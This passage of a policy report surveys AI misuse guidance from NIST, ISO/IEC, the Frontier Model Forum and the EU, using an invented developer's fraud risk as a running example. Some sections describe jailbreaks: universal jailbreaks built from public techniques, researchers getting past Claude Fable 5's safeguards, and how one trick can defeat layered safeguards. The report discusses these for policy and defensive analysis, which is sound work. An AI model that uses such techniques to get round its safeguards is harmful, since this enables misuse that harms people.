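- create technical standards for high-security AI data centres;
- remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework.

Finishing the misuse guidelines is not among the ten. The planned changes to the framework could also weaken the compromise CDT accepted in March, because CDT was relying partly on that framework to cover the risks the misuse guidelines left out.

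### The status of AI 800-1

As of early December 2026, there is no sign that NIST has finalised or withdrawn the guidelines. The second draft appears to be the latest version.

The evidence comes from several NIST pages, none of them conclusive. A March 2026 copy of *Guidelines* (2024), NIST's web page for these documents, lists only the second draft and still invites comments by March 2025. But NIST had last updated the page in January 2025, so it may have neglected it.

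NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, part of a project on applying NIST's catalogue of security controls to AI, is better evidence because NIST updated it in January 2026. The page describes "Draft AI 800-1" as a resource for developers and proposes matching the controls to the draft's practices. NIST would be unlikely to plan this if it had withdrawn the draft. The project's main page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still called the document a draft after an update on 20 October 2026, but that update was mainly a change of name, so the wording may be left over from an earlier version.

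NIST's March 2026 slides suggest the opposite. They list three newer documents in the same series, AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4, and two sets of guidelines in preparation, but not AI 800-1. However, the list is on a slide about evaluating AI, so NIST may have left out the misuse guidelines because they cover much more than evaluation.

NIST may also have replaced the number AI 800-1. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a new draft of a report on attacks against AI systems and changed its number from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102. By the same pattern, AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801, which is the number of NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the government's new term for AI). That draft covers only one part of the subject of AI 800-1. One example is weak evidence for a pattern, and the number does not establish that NIST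 meant to replace the misuse guidelines.

### Why there is no final text

NIST published a second draft, three times as long as the first, about four months after the first round of comments. Almost 21 months have passed since the second round closed, and NIST has not explained the delay.

One explanation is that political priorities changed. The timing fits, since the guidelines lost their main mandate within a week and their publisher got a new mission within five months. The center has also produced other guidance since then.

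There is also a possible precedent in a different NIST study, on weaknesses in AI systems. According to The Decoder's account of reporting by WIRED, people familiar with the study said the government withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming administration. However, a former employee said publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. The institute did publish the second draft of the misuse guidelines in the last days of his presidency.

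The other explanation is that the science was too weak. SIIA had stressed the limits of measuring misuse risk in the first round, and the institute conceded in the second draft that some objectives might be hard to achieve fully. The letters of March 2025 included requests for evidence on safeguards that did not yet exist. NIST's later work on evaluation and uplift studies fits either explanation. The agency may have been trying to fill these gaps first, or it may have been following the AI Action Plan, which also called for better evaluation.

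A change of priorities is probably the main reason for the delay. The science was just as weak when the institute published its two drafts, and a voluntary guideline can be final while admitting gaps in knowledge, as NIST showed when it finalized its generative AI companion in 2024. NIST could have made most of the changes that commenters wanted without new research. Scientific difficulty may still have contributed, because new leaders with fewer staff would have had good reason to set aside a document that was hard to defend in detail. The threatened job cuts alone could explain much of the delay if they reached the people who wrote the draft.

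Better evidence could separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | If priorities changed | If the science was too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Internal schedules and any third draft | Work stopped soon after an instruction or a change of leadership | Work continued until reviewers got stuck on particular practices |
| Accounts from people who worked on the text | Officials told them to stop or not to publish | Experts could not agree on methods |
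| Which practices NIST reuses elsewhere | Testing and security return, but release decisions and accountability do not | Simple practices return first, while thresholds and tests of safeguards wait |
| What NIST does once test methods improve | The draft stays as it is | NIST returns to the draft |

Internal records would be the most useful evidence, and a freedom-of-information request might obtain some of them. Some evidence on the reuse of practices is already available. By March 2026 the center had turned to evaluation, statistics, monitoring after release and the security of agents. Its list did not cover how a developer should decide whether to release a model, or whom the developer should tell about deficiencies in its risk management. Guidance on whom to tell would need little new science, so its absence is slight evidence for the political explanation.

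## The ISO/IEC standard on AI impact assessment

While NIST was revising its misuse guidelines, ISO and IEC were finishing a standard on how organisations should assess the effects of their AI systems on people and society. They published *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) as ISO/IEC 42005 on 28 May 2025. Unlike AI 800-1, the standard is final, but it works best for a system with a definite purpose, which a dual-use foundation model lacks.

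The standard comes from SC 42, which ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) describes as the international committee responsible for AI standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs SC 42's secretariat, and the committee's working group on foundational standards handled the project. *Information technology*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, dates the start of work to 9 August 2022, which was almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

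DIN lists a first public draft from February 2024. The committee registered a final text on 18 October 2024, and ISO/IEC held the last vote from 19 February to 16 April 2025. The whole process took 1,023 days, nearly four times as long as the executive order gave NIST.

### How the assessment works

The final draft ISO/IEC prepared in January 2025 defines an impact assessment as a "formal, documented process" for considering the effects of an AI system on individuals, groups and societies. For example, a hospital might assess a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency before using it.

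The hospital first decides when to assess the system. ISO (2025) recommends assessing it throughout its life, from design to monitoring after release. Under the final draft, an organisation should also consider reassessing a system when its users, data, performance or applicable laws change, and should complete any reassessment before making the change. The hospital would therefore reassess the system before using it on children. It could start with a shorter assessment to find out whether the system is risky enough to need a full one, but it should write down what it counts as "high-risk".

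The hospital then describes the system. The standard has headings for the system's capabilities, purpose, intended and unintended uses, data, algorithms and models, and for the places and languages in which it will operate. The hospital might record that the supplier trained the system only on data from adults in another country.

It also considers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the final draft defines as use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". For example, a tired nurse might accept every ranking without looking at the patient. The definition comes from an older ISO/IEC guide on safety and suits accidents with ordinary products better than crime. A note to it mentions children, elderly people and people with disabilities.

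Next, the hospital identifies who is affected. Patients and nurses are affected directly, while relatives and regulators have a less direct interest. The hospital lists the benefits and harms for these groups under a set of topics, which include fairness, reliability, safety, security and privacy, according to the British standards body BSI (2025). It should also estimate how large and how likely each effect is, according to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, an account of the standard by the law firm CMS. The hospital can then choose measures to reduce the harms, such as having a doctor check every patient whom the system ranks as least urgent.

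Finally, CMS reports that an organisation should specify who approves the assessment and when outside validation is needed. It should also set thresholds for sensitive uses in advance and say what happens when a system crosses one. The hospital might have its medical director approve most systems but send any that could delay urgent care to an ethics committee. It would then monitor the system and review the assessment periodically.

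### The link to certification

ISO/IEC 42005 is a guidance standard, so a company cannot fail it. CMS refers to the standard's "requirements" and often writes "must", but the recommendations themselves use "should".

An organisation can get certified to a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews it uses to manage its work on AI. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect people and society, and an annex to ISO/IEC 42005 explains how the two standards fit together. An auditor could record a finding against a company for having no impact assessments, but not for doing them differently from ISO/IEC 42005.

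The guidance could still become binding through contracts, for example if the hospital's contract required its supplier to follow ISO/IEC 42005. CMS advises companies to use the standard to meet customers' expectations and to show regulators that they have been careful.

AI developers already use certification to reassure customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both have public ISO/IEC 42001 certifications, according to *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* (2026), a blog post by the security company Bright Defense. A certificate is evidence about how a company manages AI, but it does not establish that the company's models are safe.

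### Applying it to a general-purpose model

Marlpit, the invented developer whose model might help fraudsters, could follow some of these steps as easily as the hospital. Others require specifying a purpose or a group of affected people, which Marlpit cannot do.

| Step | Hospital's ranking system | Marlpit's general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before first use and before each major change | Works: before release and before each new version |
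| Data and model | Describe the supplier's training data and method | Works, though the data may be too large to describe in detail |
| Intended use | Rank emergency patients | Mostly fails: "answer questions and write text" rules out very little |
| Affected people | Patients and staff | Mostly fails: almost anyone, including fraud victims who never use the model |
| Benefits and harms | Compare waiting times and missed emergencies | Works only for particular uses that Marlpit picks out |
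| Approval | The medical director signs | Works, but the person who signs may have little evidence |

ISO and IEC widened the wording a little. An earlier description of the scope, on a page that records the ISO/IEC text of October 2024, covers a system's "intended and foreseeable applications", while the published scope drops "intended". This was probably an editorial change, since developers can foresee the uses they intend. Either way, Marlpit would still have to work out which of thousands of foreseeable uses to assess.

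One solution is to leave much of the assessment to the companies that build products on the model. The final draft allows an organisation to assess one component of a system and describe its own role, such as "model provider". Marlpit could document the model, and a letting agency that uses it to answer tenants could assess the effects on them, since the agency knows far more about its tenants than Marlpit does.

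This division of labour has two drawbacks. If 50 companies build on the model, an update by Marlpit could give all 50 a reason to reassess their products. And none of those companies is responsible for a fraudster who uses Marlpit's own chat website, or for a thief who copies the weights.

Marlpit could instead look at how people use the model. If one conversation in 10,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no fraud. Such a sample would be good for finding common uses, such as homework, but poor for finding rare and serious ones. It would also come too late to inform the decision to release the model.

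The definition of foreseeable misuse causes a further problem. If Marlpit designed its website for the general public, a fraudster who signs up is arguably an intended user behaving in a predictable way, but a thief who steals the weights is not. Marlpit could include both under "unintended use", which the final draft defines as a use for which the system is not designed. A careful company could therefore include deliberate misuse in its assessment, but a less careful one could leave much of it out and cite the narrower definition of foreseeable misuse.

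NIST's threat profiles make this harder to avoid because they start with a malicious actor. The published ISO/IEC standard covers system failures and foreseeable misuse in less than a page, compared with about three pages on benefits and harms.

### Effects on people and dangerous capabilities

An impact assessment starts with a system in use and considers how it will affect people, while a capability test measures whether a model can do a particular task. Squire's simulated furniture scam was a capability test, and its result did not depend on how the developers intended their models to be used. This makes such tests well suited to general-purpose models.

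But a capability test leaves out most of what an impact assessment covers. Squire's results do not show whether real victims could afford their losses, or what honest users would lose if Marlpit withheld the model. Even an uplift study, the subject of NIST's November 2026 draft, would not answer these questions.

A model can also do well on one kind of assessment and badly on the other. Marlpit's model might show no dangerous capabilities in any test and still harm thousands of tenants by giving them wrong advice about eviction. Or it might be very good at deceiving strangers but do little damage because only a few verified researchers can use it.

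Marlpit therefore needs both. It could record the results of its fraud tests under the standard's heading for capabilities, then use them to estimate the harm to potential victims, though getting from the results to the estimate would be the hard part.

### Is a process standard the right first step?

The main argument for starting with process is that methods change faster than standards. NIST's second draft suggests that if SC 42 had written the simpler chemical and biological tests into its standard in 2022, they might have been out of date before publication. The advice to reassess a system before changing it is still good whichever test a company uses.

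A settled process can also make better methods easier to adopt. If Marlpit already has a person responsible for assessments, a record of past results and a rule that every model release needs approval, it can add a new fraud test in a few days. Without these, a worrying test result might never reach anyone who can delay the release.

The main objection to a process standard is that an organisation can follow it fully without learning whether its model is dangerous. Marlpit could describe its model as "able to write persuasive text", list fraud as an unintended use, ban it in the terms of service and have a director approve the assessment. Every statement would be true, but if Marlpit never tested whether the model could run a scam, the director would know no more about that danger than before.

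This matters more if customers take the paperwork as proof of safety. CMS tells companies that following international best practice can be "a powerful differentiator" when they compete for clients. A company seeking that advantage has a reason to complete the assessment, but not necessarily to run a test that might produce bad results.

The first argument is right about the order of work, and the second about how useful the result is in the meantime. For the hospital, the process would probably uncover real problems, because staff and patients can describe how the system might fail them. For a dangerous capability, discussion can't supply the missing information, so the process is only as good as the tests behind it. It would help if the guidance also asked organisations to state which misuse tests they ran, and to write "none" if they ran none.

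### New ISO/IEC work on testing

SC 42 is also writing documents about testing. Most are technical specifications, which can include requirements. ISO uses this format when a subject is still developing or experts are not ready to agree on a full standard.

- *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), published in November 2025, applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. Testers use the risks of a system to choose suitable test methods.
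- *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026) is a draft of Part 3. It covers ways to check a system, including mathematical proof methods and simulation.
- *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will give guidance on red-teaming for any kind of AI, including how to identify risks and ways of attacking a system, and how to plan and carry out the exercise.
- *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI* will be Part 8. It will contain requirements as well as guidance, and its idea of quality includes safety.
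- *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2026), from July 2026, is a technical report, which gives information and sets no requirements.

None of these titles mentions general-purpose models. Part 8 comes closest because its scope includes chatbots that take written prompts and produce text. It would exclude models that work with images or sound, at least for those functions.

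Part 8 could also be the most useful to Marlpit, because it will cover how to analyse and interpret results, including those of red-teaming. The published scope of Part 7 includes planning and carrying out a red-teaming exercise, but not how many failed attempts are enough to be reassuring.

Both documents are at an early stage. SC 42 registered the red-teaming project, Part 7, on 15 April 2025, and DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026. A working group has prepared a draft of Part 8, on generative AI, which builds on Part 7, so delays to Part 7 could also delay Part 8.

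### NIST's zero drafts

To speed up this system, NIST announced a pilot project in March 2025 to write "zero drafts", which are detailed early proposals for standards. NIST says people had repeatedly raised concerns that AI standards take too long and that too few kinds of experts help write them. Under the pilot, NIST collects views from anyone who wants to contribute, publishes an outline and then a draft, revises it, and submits the result to a standards body.

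NIST offered four possible topics and chose two, documentation and testing. The other two were the terminology of AI systems and ways to reduce the risks of AI-generated content. NIST was looking for topics with a "science-backed body of work". Deciding when a model is too dangerous to release was not among the four.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out what developers should publish about their datasets and models. The first draft came out in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September. NIST plans to submit the final version to the US committee that takes part in SC 42. If both committees accept it as a project, NIST will have only "one voice among many" in what happens next.

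Unlike ISO/IEC 42005, this draft contains requirements that a document can fail to meet. But only one of the eight fields in the basic template for models is compulsory, the one that identifies the model. The governance field is recommended, and the other six, including intended use, training and evaluation, are optional. Marlpit could meet the basic template by publishing little more than the model's name and version number.

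The draft also includes a more detailed default profile, which recommends describing the intended use and the evaluations. Outside evaluations remain optional. The profile recommends analyzing risks and impacts only if someone has already publicly documented harm and traced it to the same model or a similar one. For a dataset, the same condition makes a risk analysis compulsory. Fraud might well meet the condition, but a danger that has not yet caused harm, such as help with a new biological weapon, would not. NIST's misuse guidelines, by contrast, had developers look for such dangers in advance.

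Amironesei and Dunietz limit the draft to the model itself, meaning its structure and weights. Marlpit could describe how it trained the model to refuse to help with fraud, but the filters that check the model's answers are outside the scope. NIST considers practices for documenting whole systems less mature and has left them for later.

The testing draft is further behind, with only an outline published by NIST at the end of July 2026. The draft will give organisations a general framework for deciding what to test, but it "will not focus on specific TEVV methods" (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), so it is unlikely to settle which fraud test Marlpit should use.

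It is too early to tell whether the pilot will save time. NIST took 16 months from the announcement to the first draft. If it submitted the final text in January 2027 and SC 42 then took as long as it did with ISO/IEC 42005, the standard would appear in late 2029. NIST hopes to be faster by submitting its texts "at an advanced stage", according to *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, who leads its AI standards group.

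The documentation draft lets anyone write a profile for a particular domain or level of risk, and a profile can make optional fields compulsory. An industry group or a regulator could write one for dual-use foundation models that requires developers to publish the results of their misuse tests, except for details that would help criminals. An outsider could then fail Marlpit for leaving out its fraud results, although whoever writes the profile would still have to decide which tests count.

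## The Frontier Model Forum's issue briefs and technical reports

The companies that train the most capable models have also written guidance through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It had the same six members in June 2026, when its executive director, in the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, described it to a US House subcommittee as an industry-supported nonprofit.

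By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs, which are short papers on one subject, and five longer technical reports. Member companies supply most of the content. For its first brief on safety evaluations, the Forum interviewed and held workshops with experts from these companies, adding outside views "where possible". For a later brief on biology, it also held discussions with people from universities and government. On its *Safety Frameworks Workstream* page, the Forum promises "careful review" before publication, but readers cannot easily tell who did the reviewing. For example, its main report on thresholds does not list its authors or reviewers.

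### The commitments behind the frameworks

On 21 July 2023, five days before the Forum's launch, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks, and to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards. All six of the Forum's current members were among the seven.

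Unlike these commitments, frontier safety frameworks specify what a company will do if its tests find dangerous capabilities. A framework is a published company policy that also states which capabilities the company tests for. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum counted 12 major developers that had done so by April 2025. The Seoul promises were voluntary too, although some laws now require frameworks.

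The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from 8 November 2024, organizes the Seoul commitments into five parts. It recommends that a company identify severe risks, set thresholds, explain how it will assess its models against them, describe its safeguards, and say who makes sure the company follows the framework. The company should also explain why it chose its thresholds, a recommendation that neither NIST draft included.

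The strongest part is the recommendation that a company commit to action, such as restricting further development and release, if a model passes a threshold before the company has effective safeguards. The Forum wrote that all existing frameworks contained this commitment.

### A shared vocabulary for tests

The Forum had begun with testing, publishing *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* on 31 July 2024, five days after NIST's first draft on misuse. It advised developers to test the finished product as well as the model inside it, vary the wording of their prompts, and test both ordinary use and deliberate attacks. It also warned that researchers had little scientific consensus to draw on. The Forum repeated several of these points in its letter to NIST that September.

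The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published on 20 December 2024, classifies tests by method and by purpose. The methods are benchmarks (standardised sets of tasks), red-teaming, and controlled trials with human participants. The taxonomy divides tests by purpose into maximal capability evaluations, which measure the most a model can do without safeguards; safeguard evaluations, which measure what users can still get out of it with safeguards in place; and uplift studies, which measure how much it helps people.

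Marlpit, the invented developer, would need the first kind to learn what a thief could do with its model and the second to learn what a customer could do on its website. The distinction is useful, but NIST published a different classification less than a month later. Squire's simulated furniture scam is a "simulation" in NIST's classification but would probably be a "benchmark" in the Forum's, so two companies could describe the same test in different terms.

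The other classification covers biology. In an appendix, the Frontier Model Forum lists 18 public documents that report or describe biological safety tests. Only six involved a controlled study, so most of the listed evidence concerned what models knew or could do rather than how much they helped people.

### From a harmful outcome to a test result

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares four kinds of threshold a company can set, based on training compute, estimated risk, the model's capabilities, or how far the model would enable a particular harmful outcome. Most frameworks use capability thresholds as a compromise between compute and risk, as Koessler and colleagues had advised. The Forum published the brief three weeks after NIST dropped risk thresholds from its recommended practices.

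A company still has to get from the harm it fears to a test it can run. Suppose Marlpit wants to set a threshold for biological weapons. (Its fraud profile would probably not qualify, because the Forum's members reserve their frameworks for harms such as mass casualties or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.)

1. Outcome. Marlpit chooses a harm to prevent, such as an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. That is one of the levels at which the British government's risk register classes an event as catastrophic.
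2. Capability. It decides what a model would have to do to make such an attack much more likely. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the members' frameworks typically ask whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources.
3. Obstacle. Experts identify something that stops most such people today, such as a lack of laboratory skill.
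4. Test. Marlpit finds a safe task that should reveal whether the model removes the obstacle, such as answering questions about experiments that have gone wrong.
5. Result. It compares the score with a reference point, often the score of human experts.

Only the last step is a measurement. Suppose experts answer 60% of the questions correctly, novices with a search engine answer 20%, and novices with Marlpit's model answer 45%. The model adds 25 percentage points but leaves its users 15 points below the experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers may take a score "well below expert level" as evidence that the obstacle remains. Marlpit has to judge whether a 15-point gap counts as "well below". It also has to assume that people need nearly expert skill to be dangerous, which the Forum acknowledges is an assumption.

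The earlier steps involve judgement too. The experts may have picked the wrong obstacle, and a model that fails at one task could still help in a way nobody tested. The frameworks describe the help that matters as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum accepts that this leaves each developer to decide what qualifies and makes companies hard to compare.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three ways to gather the evidence, ordered from least to most resource-intensive. A relative capability assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe, and takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model removes an obstacle, as in Marlpit's example, and takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. A threat simulation has people or the model work through a large part of a realistic but harmless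 version of the attack. It provides the most direct evidence but takes too many resources to repeat for every model.

The method that takes the least work can let small increases add up. If Marlpit accepts each new model because it scores only three points above the last, its fifth new model could be 15 points above the one it originally judged safe. Some developers therefore decide in advance how large an increase, or how much time, will trigger a fuller assessment.

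Even a good simulation does not give a figure for risk. The organisers may provide a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would struggle to get, which makes an attack look easier than it is. A study that is small or uses a harmless substitute can also miss a real danger. The Forum wrote that there was "no established consensus on methodology" for estimating real-world risk from these results. It listed NIST's unfinished draft guidelines on misuse among its sources, so the draft had some influence on the industry's own guidance.

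### Two companies' thresholds

The members' thresholds look similar but differ in their details. The table shows Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for help to people without advanced training, as of May and June 2025.

| | Anthropic ("CBRN-3") | OpenAI ("High") |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic background in science or technology | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background |
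| With what | Obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| How much help | Enough to "significantly assist" | "Meaningful" assistance |
| Compared with | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 |
| If a rival has weaker safeguards | May reconsider its own once the rival passes a threshold or is about to; must stay stricter than the rival and call for regulation | May adjust its own once the rival has released a system; must stay stricter, announce the change and confirm that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk |

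The baseline year could change the result. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the resources of 2023, unlike those of 2021, arguably include early chatbots. Suppose novices succeed at a task 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 15% with the resources of 2023 and 30% with a new model. The model triples their success rate against OpenAI's 2021 baseline but only doubles it against Anthropic's 2023 baseline. One company could call the increase significant and the other not, even if both applied their own frameworks correctly.

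Both companies measured capability against a fixed year but let their safeguards depend partly on their rivals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the gradual rise in risk under a moving baseline as "risk creep", but notes that a fixed baseline may hold back a careful company while others go ahead. Under these two frameworks, neither company could lower its safeguards to a rival's level, but one careless developer could lead both to lower theirs to just above its own. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is the main protection against this, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the condition.

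Four of the Forum's six members have since loosened the commitment that the Forum found in every framework in 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches their red lines, and some of them cite what competitors do. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but anyone can check this finding against successive versions of the frameworks.

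### Safeguards and outside assessors

A model that passes a capability threshold may still be safe to release if its safeguards work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes five kinds of safeguard and their known limits:

- Limiting what the model knows, for example by filtering its training data. Someone can put the missing knowledge back through a prompt or further training, and the same knowledge often has good uses.
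- Training the model to refuse harmful requests. Whether this can be made reliable is an open question.
- Detecting misuse and stepping in. A sensitive filter blocks many harmless requests, and a lenient one misses harmful ones.
- Controlling access, for example by checking identities. This can intrude on users' privacy.
- Helping others defend themselves, for example by supporting better screening of DNA orders. This depends on people outside the company.

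Companies usually combine several safeguards, and the Forum describes testing them separately and together. Suppose Marlpit's refusal training fails against 10% of attacks and its filter also misses 10%. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get through both. But if the same trick defeats both, up to 10% could get through, and separate tests would not show the difference. Many developers also give their testers more access than a real attacker would have, so that the results are conservative.

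The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) covers assessments by people outside the company. An outsider can confirm a company's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, test the model by a different method, or contribute expertise the company lacks. If Marlpit hired a virologist to help write questions, the virologist would be contributing expertise, which would do little to reassure someone who distrusted Marlpit's conclusions.

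According to the Forum, replication often reveals errors in the original test or shows that a score depends on small changes in wording. But few organisations can do this work, and the Forum wrote that prescribed standards "do not exist at this time". Developers decide when to involve outsiders and how much to show them.

### The evidence in 2026

The Forum's four technical reports of 2025 had dealt mostly with general methods. In 2026 it turned to narrower subjects:

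- *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (27 January), on monitoring a model's written reasoning;
- *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (30 January), a research update;
- Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) (13 February), its first technical report on a single kind of danger;
- *Adversarial Distillation* (23 February), on copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers;
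- *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May), in which the Frontier Model Forum separates three tasks that people often confuse;
- *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (3 June);
- *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (7 July);
- *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (31 July), on a combination that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had wanted NIST to cover.

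Researchers outside the Forum have also collected evidence on safeguards. GovAI's August 2026 review, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, sets out the evidence, limitations and open research questions for data filtering, training after the main training run, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release. There is now enough published work to review each of these practices separately, which is progress since July 2024, when the U.S. AI Safety Institute described methods for judging safeguards as being at an early stage. But evidence about a practice does not show that a particular company's version of it will work.

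AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports recent research on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that defeat its safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. The researchers combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. This is strong evidence that those two models' safeguards were weak, but weaker evidence about real harm, since an attacker would still need to act on the answers without the company noticing.

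A single failure can also have large consequences. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of a model with strong hacking abilities, in June 2026. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), US officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had got past its safeguards. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut off all public access, without an agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was.

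When Anthropic made the model available again, it published an early draft of a severity scale. The Frontier Model Forum then published version 1.0 of its own scale in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Ferreira (2026) reported on the framework on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The framework scores a successful jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover.

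The scale could help a company decide which flaw to fix first. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give similar ratings and whether higher ratings mean more risk. If both are true, the Forum will have a repeatable measurement with some link to harm, at least for cyberattacks. It would still need a rule for how severe a jailbreak must be before a company withdraws its model.

### Should companies write their own guidance?

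The best argument for letting companies draft is that they have information others lack. Their staff know how long a test takes, how a model changes late in training and which safeguards customers will tolerate. They can also work fast. The Forum published four technical reports in 15 weeks in 2025, whereas ISO and IEC spent 1,023 days on one standard. The jailbreak scale came out about five months after the incident with Claude Fable 5.

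One objection to the Forum's papers is that its members are self-interested. A company with a launch date benefits if two weeks counts as a normal time for testing, and an outsider cannot tell from the Forum's report whether two weeks is enough. But members also have reasons to want each other to be careful, because a disaster at one company would hurt them all. The researchers who got past Anthropic's safeguards included some from Amazon, a fellow member. The papers also state openly what nobody knows, which helps researchers but gives members a reason to promise less.

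Critics can also object that outsiders have little say. The technical reports of June 2025 invite feedback by email, but only after publication and with no deadline or promise to revise. The jailbreak scale is an improvement because it is open for public comment until 21 December 2026, with a commitment to review the comments. However, the members will still help decide which comments to accept, and the Forum has not promised to publish the comments it receives.

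Another worry is that six competitors will agree only on what the least willing of them accepts. The table shows how far they agreed in the main papers.

| Paper | What members agree on | What each company decides | What the Forum calls unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early practices, July 2024 | Test products as well as models; vary the prompts | When to measure marginal risk | How best to test for particular dangers |
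| Components, November 2024 | Five parts of a framework | How often to assess; what to publish | Which dangers to add to CBRN and cyber |
| Types of evaluation, December 2024 | Names for methods and purposes | Which tests to run | How deeply and how often to test |
| Thresholds, February 2025 | Set them before development | Which kind to use | How to tell that a model has crossed one |
| Capability assessments, April 2025 | Tie tests to specific threats | Which kind of assessment to use | How to turn results into risk estimates |
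| Biosafety thresholds, May 2025 | Significant help to non-experts calls for more scrutiny or safeguards | What "significant" means | How much evidence is enough |
| Risk thresholds, June 2025 | Check capability first, then the risk left after safeguards | Which baseline to use | How much risk is acceptable |
| Mitigations, June 2025 | Use several layers and test them | Which safeguards to use | Whether refusal training can be reliable |
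| Outside assessment, August 2025 | It adds to internal work but cannot replace it | When to use it and how much access to give | Common standards for assessors |

The members mostly agree on which steps to take but let each company set its own level of safety. Weak science explains much of this, but probably not all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and found that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. A company could have met the risk tolerance criterion with a clear description instead of a number, so the difficulty of estimating probabilities does not fully explain the low scores.

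A modest agreement can still be useful. It gives new developers a starting point, and the Forum's side-by-side comparisons help outsiders see which members have weaker thresholds. The Forum wrote that companies cannot settle the acceptable level of risk alone and that the decision needs public debate.

Some members may want a body with more authority. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, September 2026) describes a reported plan by the three companies to set up their own authority, modelled on FINRA, the industry body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members, powers that go well beyond publishing issue briefs. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA, and an AI authority without a similar supervisor would leave the companies judging themselves.

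## European and American rules that call for such guidance, 2025 to 2026

When nobody knows the answer to a question, a law that requires companies to manage severe risks can't leave it open as easily as a voluntary guideline can, because a regulator has to decide whether each company has complied. The European Union asked outside experts to write a code with the details missing from its law. California required each company to write and publish its own details, and some members of Congress want federal agencies to write them.

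### The legal role of the European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US executive order. The Act does not specify which dangers to test for or how much risk is acceptable.

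Harmonised standards usually supply such details in EU product law. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request, and the law presumes that a company following one complies with the duties it covers. No such standard existed for general-purpose models when their developers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Act lets developers use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published.

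Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. The code was due in May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) from Technology's Legal Edge. One of the code's three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk.

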